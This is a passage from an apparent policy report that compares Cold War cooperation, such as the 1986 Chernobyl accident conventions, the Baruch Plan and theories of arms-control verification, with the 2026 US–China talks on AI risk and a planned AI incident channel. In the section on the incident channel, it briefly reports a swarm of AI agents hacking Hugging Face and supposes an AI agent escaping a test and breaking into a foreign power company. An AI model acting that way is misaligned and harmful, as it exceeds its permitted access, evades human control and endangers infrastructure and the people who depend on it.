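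The conventions required little of governments, which is probably the main reason they were agreed so quickly. They applied only after an accident and did not require any country to make its reactors safer. Austria, Finland and West Germany wanted binding safety standards, with inspections to check compliance. The United States and many other countries objected that this would infringe on national sovereignty, and the Americans feared that governments would settle on the "lowest common denominator". The disaster had made a duty to report accidents politically possible, but it did not overcome the objections to inspections.

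### When a government must report

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) sets two main conditions for the duty to notify. The accident must have released radioactive material, or be likely to, and the release must have crossed a border, or be able to, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The duty covers reactors wherever they are, including those on warships and in space, as well as fuel plants, waste sites, transport and many uses of radioactive materials.

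The government responsible must then "forthwith" tell the IAEA and every country that the release may affect, whether or not that country has joined the convention. It can notify those countries directly or through the IAEA. The first message gives the nature of the accident, the time and, where appropriate, the exact location. The government must promptly follow it with whatever it knows about:

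- the cause and how the accident is likely to develop
- the amount, composition and height of the release
- the weather and the results of radiation monitoring
- the measures it has taken or planned to protect people outside the site

These details let a neighbouring country predict where the cloud will go and decide, for example, whether to keep cows indoors. Each member must also keep a contact point available at all times.

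The weak point is the phrase "radiological safety significance", which the convention does not define. Italy's expert objected that the country where the accident happened would decide whether it mattered to anyone else. France had similar doubts. On that reading, a Soviet government that wanted to delay notification in 1986 could have claimed it did not yet expect serious effects abroad.

American officials replied that a numerical threshold would require almost instant calculations from poor data and might discourage prompt reporting. The objection was fair, but it did not apply to a Swiss proposal that needed no calculation. Under that proposal, a government would have to notify others whenever an accident made it take measures to protect its own population. The evacuation of Pripyat would then have obliged the Soviet Union to report a day before the alarm at Forsmark. The experts did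 not adopt the Swiss rule, although the Dutch representative accepted the final text on the understanding that it implied much the same thing. An incident channel for AI between the United States and China would raise the same question of who decides which incidents must be reported.

### Accidents with weapons

Most countries at the talks wanted the duty to also cover nuclear weapons. The Australian expert said that three of the five recognised nuclear powers had favoured the broadest coverage from the start. The US expert argued against covering weapons, citing national security and saying that weapons accidents posed too small a hazard to the public to need such detailed obligations. Until the day before the final meeting, his instructions were to oppose any mention of weapons, even an implicit one.

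India's expert made the best reply, arguing that if accidents with weapons were as unlikely as their owners said, the owners would lose nothing by including them, because they would have almost nothing to report. He added that nobody was asking for military secrets, only for immediate notice that an accident had happened.

The compromise was Article 3, which says that members "may notify" others of accidents the convention does not otherwise cover. All five nuclear powers then declared that they would do so voluntarily. Leaving the most secret subject out of the binding part of the convention made agreement much easier, but neighbouring countries had to rely on a voluntary promise to be told of such accidents.

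### Asking for help and paying for it

Under the second convention, a country can ask any other member for help, directly or through the IAEA, even if the accident began elsewhere. It has to say what it needs. The other country must promptly say whether it can help and on what terms, but it may refuse. Members also tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could lend.

Under the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), the country that asks for help directs the work on its own territory, while the helpers keep immediate control of their own staff and equipment. Help may be free, but if the helper wants payment, the country that asked must reimburse it. The helper can waive or postpone the bill and must consider the needs of poorer countries. The country receiving help must also protect foreign staff from prosecution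 for what they do on duty, deal with claims against them and compensate the helper for deaths, injuries and lost equipment, except in cases of wilful misconduct. Members can opt out of several of these rules.

Luxembourg's expert pointed out that a country whose reactor contaminated a neighbour could send a team to help clean up and then charge the neighbour for the work. He thought whoever caused the contamination should pay. West Germany and Austria also wanted clearer rules on compensation. However, neither convention made the country where an accident happened liable for damage abroad, and the Soviet Union paid its neighbours nothing for the damage from Chernobyl.

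The notification convention came into force on 27 October 1986 and the assistance convention on 26 February 1987. Each needed the consent of only three countries to take effect. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, including four international organisations. Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan joined in 2025, according to *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* in the Verdragenbank, a Dutch treaty database.

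The accident also revived direct contacts between the blocs. The American and Soviet committee on civilian atomic energy, set up under a 1970s agreement, met in August 1986 for the first time in eight years. In January 1987 Finland and the Soviet Union made their own agreement on early warning and exchanging information about nuclear plants.

### Preventing the next accident

The IAEA already had a way to look for dangerous practices before an accident. Since 1983 it had sent teams of experienced managers and engineers to plants for about three weeks at a time, but only when a government invited them. None of the 16 visits up to early April 1987 was to a Warsaw Pact country. The agency had also published 60 safety codes and guides. In a 1983 survey, only nine countries had officially endorsed them or made them part of their own regulations, and three of those countries had no operating nuclear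 power plants.

The companies and state bodies that ran the plants went further than their governments had. In May 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators at a meeting in Moscow. They modeled it on an institute that American power companies had set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Since the early 1990s the association has run peer reviews, in which engineers from other operators watch a plant's staff at work and report their findings to the plant's managers.

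The association does not publish these reports. This makes it easier for an operator to admit mistakes to people who understand them, but the public cannot tell whether the operator has corrected those mistakes. The operators had a strong reason to take part, since another disaster at any plant could close plants around the world. They also had more useful knowledge to share than most diplomats did, and little of it concerned weapons.

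Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, eight years after Chernobyl, and it came into force in October 1996. It applies to civilian nuclear power plants on land. Members must have a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear energy. About every three years, they submit reports on their plants for the other members to question. The convention has no inspectors and no penalties. Its preamble, reproduced in *Nuclear Safety* (2019), reaffirms that responsibility for safety rests with the country where the plant is.

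Switzerland tried again after the Fukushima accident of 2011, proposing an amendment that would have pushed members to upgrade old reactors to newer standards. The United States and Russia were among those that opposed it. In 2015 the members instead adopted a legally non-binding declaration of principles.

### Later tests of the duty to report

Japan reported to the IAEA on the day the tsunami struck Fukushima. That was a fairly easy test, because the disaster already had the world's attention. Two later cases in Russia were harder tests.

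In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive product of nuclear fission. No country reported an accident. French experts traced the cloud to somewhere between the Volga and the Urals, and Russia's weather service later published high readings from the southern Urals, near the Mayak plant, which reprocesses used nuclear fuel. Mayak is the most likely source, but the Russian authorities denied that an accident had happened there.

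The amounts that reached other European countries were too small to endanger anyone's health. Russia could therefore argue that even a real accident at Mayak would not have met the convention's threshold. The Swiss rule of 1986 would not have helped either, because Russia announced no measures to protect its own people. To cover this case, the convention would have had to require states to report any release large enough for foreign stations to detect. That would produce many reports of harmless events, but governments could check each report against their own measurements.

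On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a Russian naval test range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five nuclear specialists. Radiation in the nearby city of Severodvinsk briefly reached up to 16 times its normal level. Russia's state nuclear company said its staff had been working on a power source using radioactive isotopes, while American officials believed the accident involved a missile powered by a small reactor.

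The difference matters legally because the convention covers any reactor but covers isotope power sources only for certain purposes, such as research or supplying electricity in space. A missile engine arguably falls outside those purposes. Russia could also say that no significant release had crossed a border, in which case it had no duty to report the accident, whichever account was true. The Soviet Union had also promised to give notice of weapons accidents, but only those with effects abroad.

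Within days, several Russian stations that monitor radioactivity for the nuclear test ban stopped sending data, and a Russian official said sharing it was voluntary. Norway's radiation authority found a trace of radioactive iodine near the Russian border but could not tell whether it came from Nyonoksa.

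## Which conditions the successes shared

Governments agreed on the nuclear accident conventions five months after Chernobyl, but they took more than twenty years to ban chemical weapons. Contrasts like this are the best evidence on what allows rivals to cooperate. The table below compares eleven Cold War cases, including one failure, the Baruch Plan of 1946, in the last row.

| Case | Who was in danger | Military value | Secrets to disclose | Who did the work | When relations worsened |
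|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polio vaccine trials | Both populations | Low | Laboratories, case numbers | Virologists | Continued after the U-2 incident of 1960 |
| Smallpox eradication | Mainly poorer countries | Low for the vaccine | Very few | WHO and local health staff | Continued after the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Both populations | Low in American eyes | None, without inspections | Diplomats | Stayed in force while the Soviet Union cheated |
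| 1972–74 science agreements | Both, for health and pollution | Mostly low | A few | Government agencies | Four of eleven ended, most others shrank |
| IIASA | Both, from common problems | Low | Very few | Researchers | US government left, a private academy kept the seat |
| Air pollution convention | Mainly downwind countries | Low | Emissions, but not the Soviet map | Scientists, diplomats | Continued after the invasion of Afghanistan |
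| Locks on nuclear weapons | Both populations | High | Only the idea | Each side's own engineers | No joint work to stop |
| 1971 nuclear accident agreement | Both populations | High | Warnings of accidents | Officials | Stayed in force |
| Naval incidents agreement | Both navies, and everyone if a clash spread | High | Very few | Naval officers | Annual reviews continued, except in June 1985 |
| Non-proliferation | Both populations | High | Some intelligence | Diplomats | Talks continued after the invasion of Afghanistan |
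| Chernobyl conventions | Both, and their neighbours | Low, with weapons left out | Facts about accidents | IAEA experts, diplomats | Stayed in force, but Russia denied a likely accident in 2017 |
| Baruch Plan | Both populations | Very high | Nearly all nuclear work | Scientists, then Baruch | Never began |

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and influential people in its government seriously considered giving them up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the plan produced that March by a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The consultants thought inspections would not be enough, so they wanted a new UN body to control the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. It would spread these plants among several countries so that no country would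 be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs only at the end.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to represent the United States in the talks, and Baruch made the plan tougher. The version he presented on 14 June threatened violators with "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" that no country could veto, and its first step was a survey of Soviet resources. Andrei Gromyko replied with a Soviet proposal five days later, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The Soviet proposal put disarmament first, requiring countries to destroy all atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, and it kept the veto.

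Whether inspection or disarmament came first, one side had to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the United States could have walked away after the survey, knowing where the Soviet uranium was and still holding all its bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviets were building. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. Baruch wanted to learn about both before deciding whether to continue.

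Ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan on 31 December, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's science information office, the Soviets objected that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The abstentions amounted to a veto, since the plan was pointless without the Soviet Union.

Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had been fully committed to a Soviet bomb since August 1945 and opposed letting foreign inspectors in. The Soviet cables in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely, though they did not necessarily want an agreement. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years. In 1948, a year before the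 first Soviet bomb test, General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile.

### Conditions that helped but were not enough

The 1946 talks on international control of atomic energy failed, even though much of what people credit for the later successes was already present. Atomic war threatened both the United States and the Soviet Union, and the destruction of two Japanese cities had shown what it would be like. The UN provided a place to negotiate, scientists wrote the first plan, and each government wanted to look like the one that favoured peace.

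Harm to both sides explains which governments supported a project more reliably than whether it succeeded. Norway and the Soviet Union received other countries' sulphur and pushed for the air pollution convention, while Britain, which sent most of its sulphur elsewhere, refused to sign the 1985 protocol. Smallpox is a partial exception because neither superpower had the disease at home, though both were paying to keep it out. The condition probably holds if "harm" includes these costs, but then it is close to the truism that governments join projects that benefit them.

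A visible disaster helps if both governments draw the same lesson from it. After Chernobyl, both wanted faster warnings. But when the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, Reagan ended talks on renewing an agreement that supported joint work on air safety. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk led to a cover-up. Most of the other projects began without any single disaster.

A neutral host was helpful but not essential. The WHO let each superpower contribute to smallpox eradication without conceding the credit to the other, but the locks, the naval agreement and the science agreements of 1972–74 succeeded without a neutral host. Both sides also have to see the host as neutral. In 1946 the Soviet physicist D. V. Skobeltsyn expected that any international atomic authority would in practice be American.

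Experts who were free to act did most of the daily work in the polio, smallpox and naval cases, and they often settled disputes before politicians heard of them. But they could not give their governments a reason to cooperate. Oppenheimer's group was free to write its own plan, but Baruch then rewrote it with the help of friends who knew little about atomic matters. Giving experts freedom can also advance a harmful project, as it did in the secret Soviet weapons programme.

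Leaders who stood to gain prestige helped start the smallpox campaign and the Apollo–Soyuz flight. The same motive made cooperation fragile, because a prominent joint project embarrasses a president when relations worsen. The Americans dropped the planned Shuttle–Salyut flight but kept much of the medical research.

### Does military value rule cooperation out?

The simplest theory is that rivals cooperate on matters with little military value and compete on the rest. It fits much of the record. Polio vaccine and a method of measuring sulphur had little military use. Nixon gave up biological weapons because his advisers saw little use for them, but kept the chemical weapons that generals thought they might need. The Baruch Plan, which failed, concerned the most powerful weapon in the world.

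Military value did not rule out cooperation. Four of the eleven successes concerned nuclear weapons or the warships that carried them. American officials told the Soviets about the locks on American nuclear weapons, and the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules for avoiding collisions.

The theory wrongly equates a weapon's importance with the advantage an agreement would give one side. In Grieco's formula, military importance raises $k$, a state's sensitivity to the gap between its rival's gain and its own. But if both sides gain 10, the gap is zero and the agreement is worth 10 to each, even at $k = 9$. Locks that prevented an unauthorised launch protected both countries about equally. Negotiators left out subjects where the gap was large, as the US Navy did with submarines shadowing other submarines.

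However, this correction also implies that governments would cooperate in cases where they rarely do. A treaty that cut both sides' missiles in proportion would leave the balance roughly where it was and save both a lot of money, yet governments rarely sign such treaties. The reason must be something other than relative gains.

### What inspectors learn besides the answer

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that arms control is rare because inspections reveal more than whether a state is cheating. They point out that fear of cheating, the usual explanation, can't be the whole answer, because a state can prove it is not cheating by letting its rival look. But an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack it. An agreement therefore has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather use the information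 than keep its word.

Their model shows how much detection an agreement needs. Leaving out the discount for later gains, and with simpler symbols, a state will not cheat if

$$[p + d(1-p)]\,S \ge pG - c$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and $d$ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. $G$ is what the cheater would gain from the new weapons, and $c$ is what the attempt costs. $S$ is the largest reward for honesty that the agreement can offer, which the cheater loses if the attempt is detected.

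Suppose $S$ is 10, $G$ is 50 and $c$ is 1. If an attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding, the right side is 4, and the agreement works if the rival can detect at least a third of attempts. If the chance is 20%, the right side rises to 9 and the rival must detect at least 87.5%. If inspections that detect more than 60% of attempts would also expose the country's defences, the two sides can limit the slow weapon but not the fast one.

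Low military value matters in this model because it reduces the temptation to cheat. If $G$ is only 5 and the chance of success is 10%, the right side is −0.5, and the agreement needs no detection. The model also implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however dangerous the weapon.

The negotiations over intermediate-range missiles succeeded after the Americans narrowed their demands for inspections. Between 1980 and 1983 they proposed inspections of any missile site at any time. The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own factories on those terms. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans asked for access to one factory, where a sensor would identify banned missiles as they left without revealing the design of permitted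 ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence. The treaty followed in 1987.

A neutral monitor could in theory do the same job as the sensor by telling each side only whether the other was complying. Coe and Vaynman doubt that governments will often trust a monitor enough for this. The CIA penetrated the UN teams that inspected Iraq in the 1990s, and Saddam Hussein obstructed visits to his palaces partly because he feared the inspectors would help someone overthrow him.

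### Telling peaceful from military use

*Dual Use Deception*, by Vaynman and Volpe, argues that whether a technology poses this problem depends on how easily an outsider can tell its military form from its civilian one, and on how widely armed forces and industry use it. The second matters because inspecting a widely used technology exposes many unrelated secrets.

Warships are widely used but look nothing like cargo ships, so governments could rely on spies and newspapers to check compliance with the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930. Uranium plants are less widely used, but the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors have to go inside. They learn little there about the country's tanks or aircraft, which helps explain why so many governments accepted IAEA inspections.

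Agreement is hardest when a technology is widely used and its peaceful and hostile uses are difficult to tell apart. By the late 1970s, armies and businesses both depended on satellites, and a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find a way to prove it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections good enough to verify a ban would reveal too much.

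Vaynman and Volpe tested their theory on 24 technologies, which they divided into 29 cases because some changed over time. In five cases the technology had both problems. Four of these led to no agreement, and the fifth led to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

The pattern is impressive, but it somewhat overstates the support for the theory. Vaynman and Volpe count the lack of any treaty on motor vehicles as strong support, although probably few governments wanted one. They count the Biological Weapons Convention as moderate support because it was so weak. By that standard, a treaty in this group could count clearly against the theory only if it had working inspections. They themselves also rated the technologies, presumably knowing how the negotiations had ended.

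The superpowers failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles in 1964, when the Americans demanded inspections, but succeeded in 1972 without them. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe think missiles had become easier to tell apart from space rockets, because missiles now stood in underground silos while the larger space rockets took off from well-known launch centres. Both changes happened in the same few years, so it is hard to isolate the cause.

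Even with these doubts, the two theories improve on the claim about military value. Rivals can cooperate on a dangerous subject if the agreement doesn't change the balance between them and each can check the other without learning much else. Most of the successes meet both conditions, and nature or geography often made the checking easy. Swedish stations could measure Soviet fallout without Moscow's permission, Norwegian stations could measure Polish sulphur, and a captain could see whether the other ship had turned. The locks on nuclear weapons needed no checking, because a country gains nothing by pretending to have secured its own bombs.

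### Starting, surviving and complying

The conditions for starting cooperation differed from those for keeping it going. To start, governments needed an interest in the result and a way to take part without giving up important secrets. Some subjects involved few secrets. In others, negotiators protected them. The Apollo and Soyuz spacecraft had to be compatible only where they docked, and the Soviet Union calculated its own sulphur flows so that foreigners would not learn where its factories were.

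Projects tended to survive a crisis if stopping them would quickly have hurt the side that stopped, if they attracted little publicity, or if no single government could close them. Low military value did not protect them. After the invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans cut exchanges on farming and ocean research almost to nothing, while exchanges on atomic energy shrank much less and the naval review went ahead. The smallpox campaign met all three conditions, but it had finished its fieldwork before 1980 and so never faced as severe a test.

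Whether states complied depended on how tempted they were to cheat and on what outsiders could observe. The Biological Weapons Convention was fairly easy to conclude once the Soviets dropped their objections, and it outlasted every crisis of the next two decades, failing only on compliance. The lack of inspections helped make the treaty easy to sign, helped it last by leaving the parties little to quarrel over, and helped the Soviet Union cheat. A treaty's survival is therefore poor evidence that its members are keeping it.

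The nuclear accident conventions had a milder form of the same weakness. Foreign stations could detect a release, but the government responsible could still deny it was serious enough to report.

### How much can eleven cases prove?

Historians remember the smallpox campaign because it worked. CSIS derived its three conditions (the WHO's help, national interest and independent experts) from that one success. The malaria campaign was also hosted by the WHO, served American interests and employed many experts, but it failed because mosquitoes spread the disease. The Soviet Union took no part, so this was not a failure of cooperation between rivals, but it shows that people who study only successes can mistake shared features for causes.

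Comparing the successes with failures helps only if both cover the same range of subjects. The best-known failures all concerned weapons: the Baruch Plan, the 1964 missile freeze, the first round on intermediate-range missiles and the anti-satellite talks. Scholars of arms control write about failed negotiations, but few people write about pollution projects that were proposed and never started. This makes military value look more decisive than it may have been. Some projects with almost no military value also failed. Soviet–American contact on cancer research under Stalin, for example, ended in a show trial.

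There are also too few cases by far to separate the effects of the conditions. Seven conditions that can each be present or absent give 128 combinations, and eleven cases can cover at most eleven. The cases are not independent either, since they involve the same two governments and sometimes the same people. The Moscow summit of May 1972 alone produced both the naval agreement and several of the science agreements. Zaidi and Dafoe similarly treat the Baruch Plan as a single observation, so they put more weight on how officials reasoned along the way than on how the talks ended.

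Détente is the most serious rival explanation for these successes. Six of the eleven cases reached agreement between 1969 and 1979. Cooperation on polio and smallpox came during the thaw after Stalin's death, and the Chernobyl conventions came under Gorbachev. Governments quite possibly decided to improve relations first and then looked for safe subjects to show it, as the Soviet choice of acid rain suggests.

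Better relations cannot explain every success. American officials let Moscow know about the locks on their nuclear weapons in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the superpowers finished the Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Vietnam War. An analysis in War on the Rocks finds that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calmer ones. Vaynman instead argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can lead rivals to take a chance on an agreement. That explanation fits the years after 1953 and 1985 better than 1972, when Brezhnev was secure in power.

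The best way to control for détente is to compare negotiations that took place at the same time. In June 1979 the superpowers signed a second agreement on long-range missiles while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were making no progress. In 1987 they banned intermediate-range missiles, and another attempt to limit anti-satellite weapons failed over the next two years. Relations between the two governments were the same within each pair, so something about the subject must have made the difference. The most likely explanation is the difficulty of verifying a ban in space, although the United States may also have been less willing to give up weapons in a field where it expected to lead.

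## What the United States and China have agreed on AI risk

The United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, and to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons under human control. American officials say the two presidents also agreed in November 2026 that humans should be involved in military decisions more generally. None of these agreements limits what either country may build, and so far only the dialogue has clearly started.

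### From Bletchley to the pause of 2025

On 1 November 2023 the United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at an international summit in England. It warned that frontier AI models, those among the most capable at a given time, could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The 28 countries that endorsed it and the European Union promised to work together to understand the risks but accepted no binding rules. Two weeks later President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, China's leader, met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI.

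Western and Chinese scientists had already begun unofficial, or Track II, talks in October 2023 with the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series much like the early Pugwash conferences. In Beijing the following March, they proposed several red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

The two governments held their own talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, both sides described the tone as constructive, but the talks produced no joint statement, project or rules. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which wanted to manage particular risks and complained about misuse of AI, including by China. The foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese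 delegation, with support from the technical ministries. The Chinese side complained about American controls on exports of AI chips and seems to have seen the meeting largely as a way to steady relations. It also wanted the United Nations to take the central role in governing AI, which the Americans did not endorse.

Biden and Xi reached a more specific understanding in Lima that November, when they affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs calls this the first time the two countries' leaders had formally ruled out letting AI decide on a nuclear strike. Both governments probably gave up little by agreeing, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. Neither country could inspect the other's safeguards, as was also the case with the 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents.

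The governments had also agreed to a second round of talks, but after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration showed little interest in it. The two governments' discussions of AI were mostly about chip exports and access to computing power.

### Claude Mythos and the Beijing summit

Interest revived in the spring of 2026 amid alarm over Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, called it a "step function jump" in power and expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google within months. Around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing in May, he told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep such models away from "non-state actors". The United States and the Soviet Union likewise both wanted to keep nuclear weapons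 from other countries.

On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments. The White House had not formally announced anything. Trump told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to agree on guardrails with a competitor, but also said he wanted some. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, an assessment of the summit by specialists, describes the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

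Over the summer, the risks became more obvious and the rivalry got worse. In July, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, or training one model on another's output. China called the accusation groundless.

### The September talks and the Washington summit

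On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, the vice-premier in charge of China's economic policy, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

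The AI talks took place during trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry called them the first dialogue on AI between the two countries, Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. The ministry presumably counted only the new series, since officials had discussed AI in Geneva two years earlier.

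Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House published a list of outcomes that included the dialogue and the incident channel. The Chinese government published its own list the next day.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese versions, which are almost identical. Both say that the dialogue will cover risks and benefits and that the two countries "agreed to establish" a channel for incidents. The Americans expected the next exchange "by November" and the Chinese "in November". The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese government kept writing "AI".

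Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) says the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups might stop disputes from escalating.

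### What is public about the incident channel

As of 17 November, neither government had said who would staff the channel, which incidents should trigger an alert or what either side must do after one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). As far as is known, neither has published any rules since.

The descriptions of what would trigger a notification do not quite match. In September Bessent spoke of incidents that could threaten national security, while the summit lists mention only "incidents". By November he was speaking of serious incidents involving a country's own models. The hack of Hugging Face was serious and involved American models, so the United States might have had to tell China about it under the November description, but under the September one American officials could have decided that it did not threaten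 China's security and said nothing. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents had a similar gap, but it did specify what the first message should contain.

Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to EconoTimes, that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from the United States and would have to decide quickly whether somebody had ordered it. A prompt call could help, but only if the Americans already knew about the escape and the Chinese believed them.

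The Americans might well not know about a failure, because companies run the models and are likely to notice it first. Yet Lim and Kok note that the plan has no role for the private sector. They also recall that in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. A new line does not solve that problem if officials are unwilling to answer it.

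Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is more hopeful. He told Lim and Kok that the channel could become the first US–China mechanism designed for AI crises, and that the two sides would need to recognise shared vulnerabilities without having to trust each other first. He would add designated contacts, emergency procedures and a system for classifying incidents. These additions are sensible, and none would require either country to disclose how its models work.

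### Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose. He told the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems and warned against illusions about their differences. The Chinese government's public summary did not list these areas.

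Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips. The new restrictions also cover data centres outside China where Chinese customers rent computing power. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour on the sidelines of a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. The mood was warm despite the controls. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a brief hug at the airport.

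The main news about AI came a day later, when Bessent, back in the United States, told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target in a skirmish would break the first rule but perhaps not the second.

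"Involved" is also vague. An officer who has ten seconds to approve each target on a list that software has drawn up is involved, but may not be exercising much judgment. People outside the armed forces could not easily tell how long the officer had, or whether an officer approved the targets at all.

China has not publicly confirmed Bessent's version. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but the article does not mention an agreement on military decisions. Bessent may still be right, since governments often leave things out of their summaries. But the evidence for the understanding is one official's television interview, whereas the White House itself announced the narrower nuclear statement of 2024. Udinmwen reported on 28 November,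 in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

### Two accounts of the same talks

Trump has continued to criticize AI rules while his treasury secretary negotiates with China. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before meeting Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", referring to the US Department of Justice. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

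These positions are at least partly compatible. A government can want a channel for exchanging warnings about accidents with another government and still oppose a global regulator or limits on its own companies. Bessent combines the two positions by arguing that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

Xi presents China as the more responsible power. At the White House he said the countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Roytburg notes that Xi's remarks about human control closely resembled what speakers had told the UN Security Council the day before. One of them was Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had taken part in the unofficial dialogues.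 This is only weak evidence that they influenced him, because the 2024 nuclear statement already used the phrase "human control".

China has other reasons to sound cooperative. Xi's main requests in Washington included looser chip controls, and in July his government launched its own AI organisation with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Each side also tells its public that the other is behind or worried. Trump said in May that Xi was "very surprised" by American progress. In July, according to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said the Americans wanted to talk because they feared China was gaining the upper hand.

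Economic officials run the new talks on both sides, whereas diplomats and security officials ran the Geneva round. Bessent and He have direct access to their presidents, which probably helped them agree on a channel within a week. But they also negotiate over tariffs, so either could easily make progress on AI depend on a trade concession. Bessent insists that the military understanding has "nothing to do with competition", which amounts to a promise to keep it separate from other disputes. It is unclear whether that promise would survive a serious quarrel.

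### What is operating

The commitments differ in how firmly the two governments have made them and in how far they have carried them out. This was the position in early December 2026:

| Commitment | Who has announced it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear weapons use | Both presidents, November 2024 | Agreed, with no known way to check |
| AI dialogue | Both governments | Operating, with one round in New York in September |
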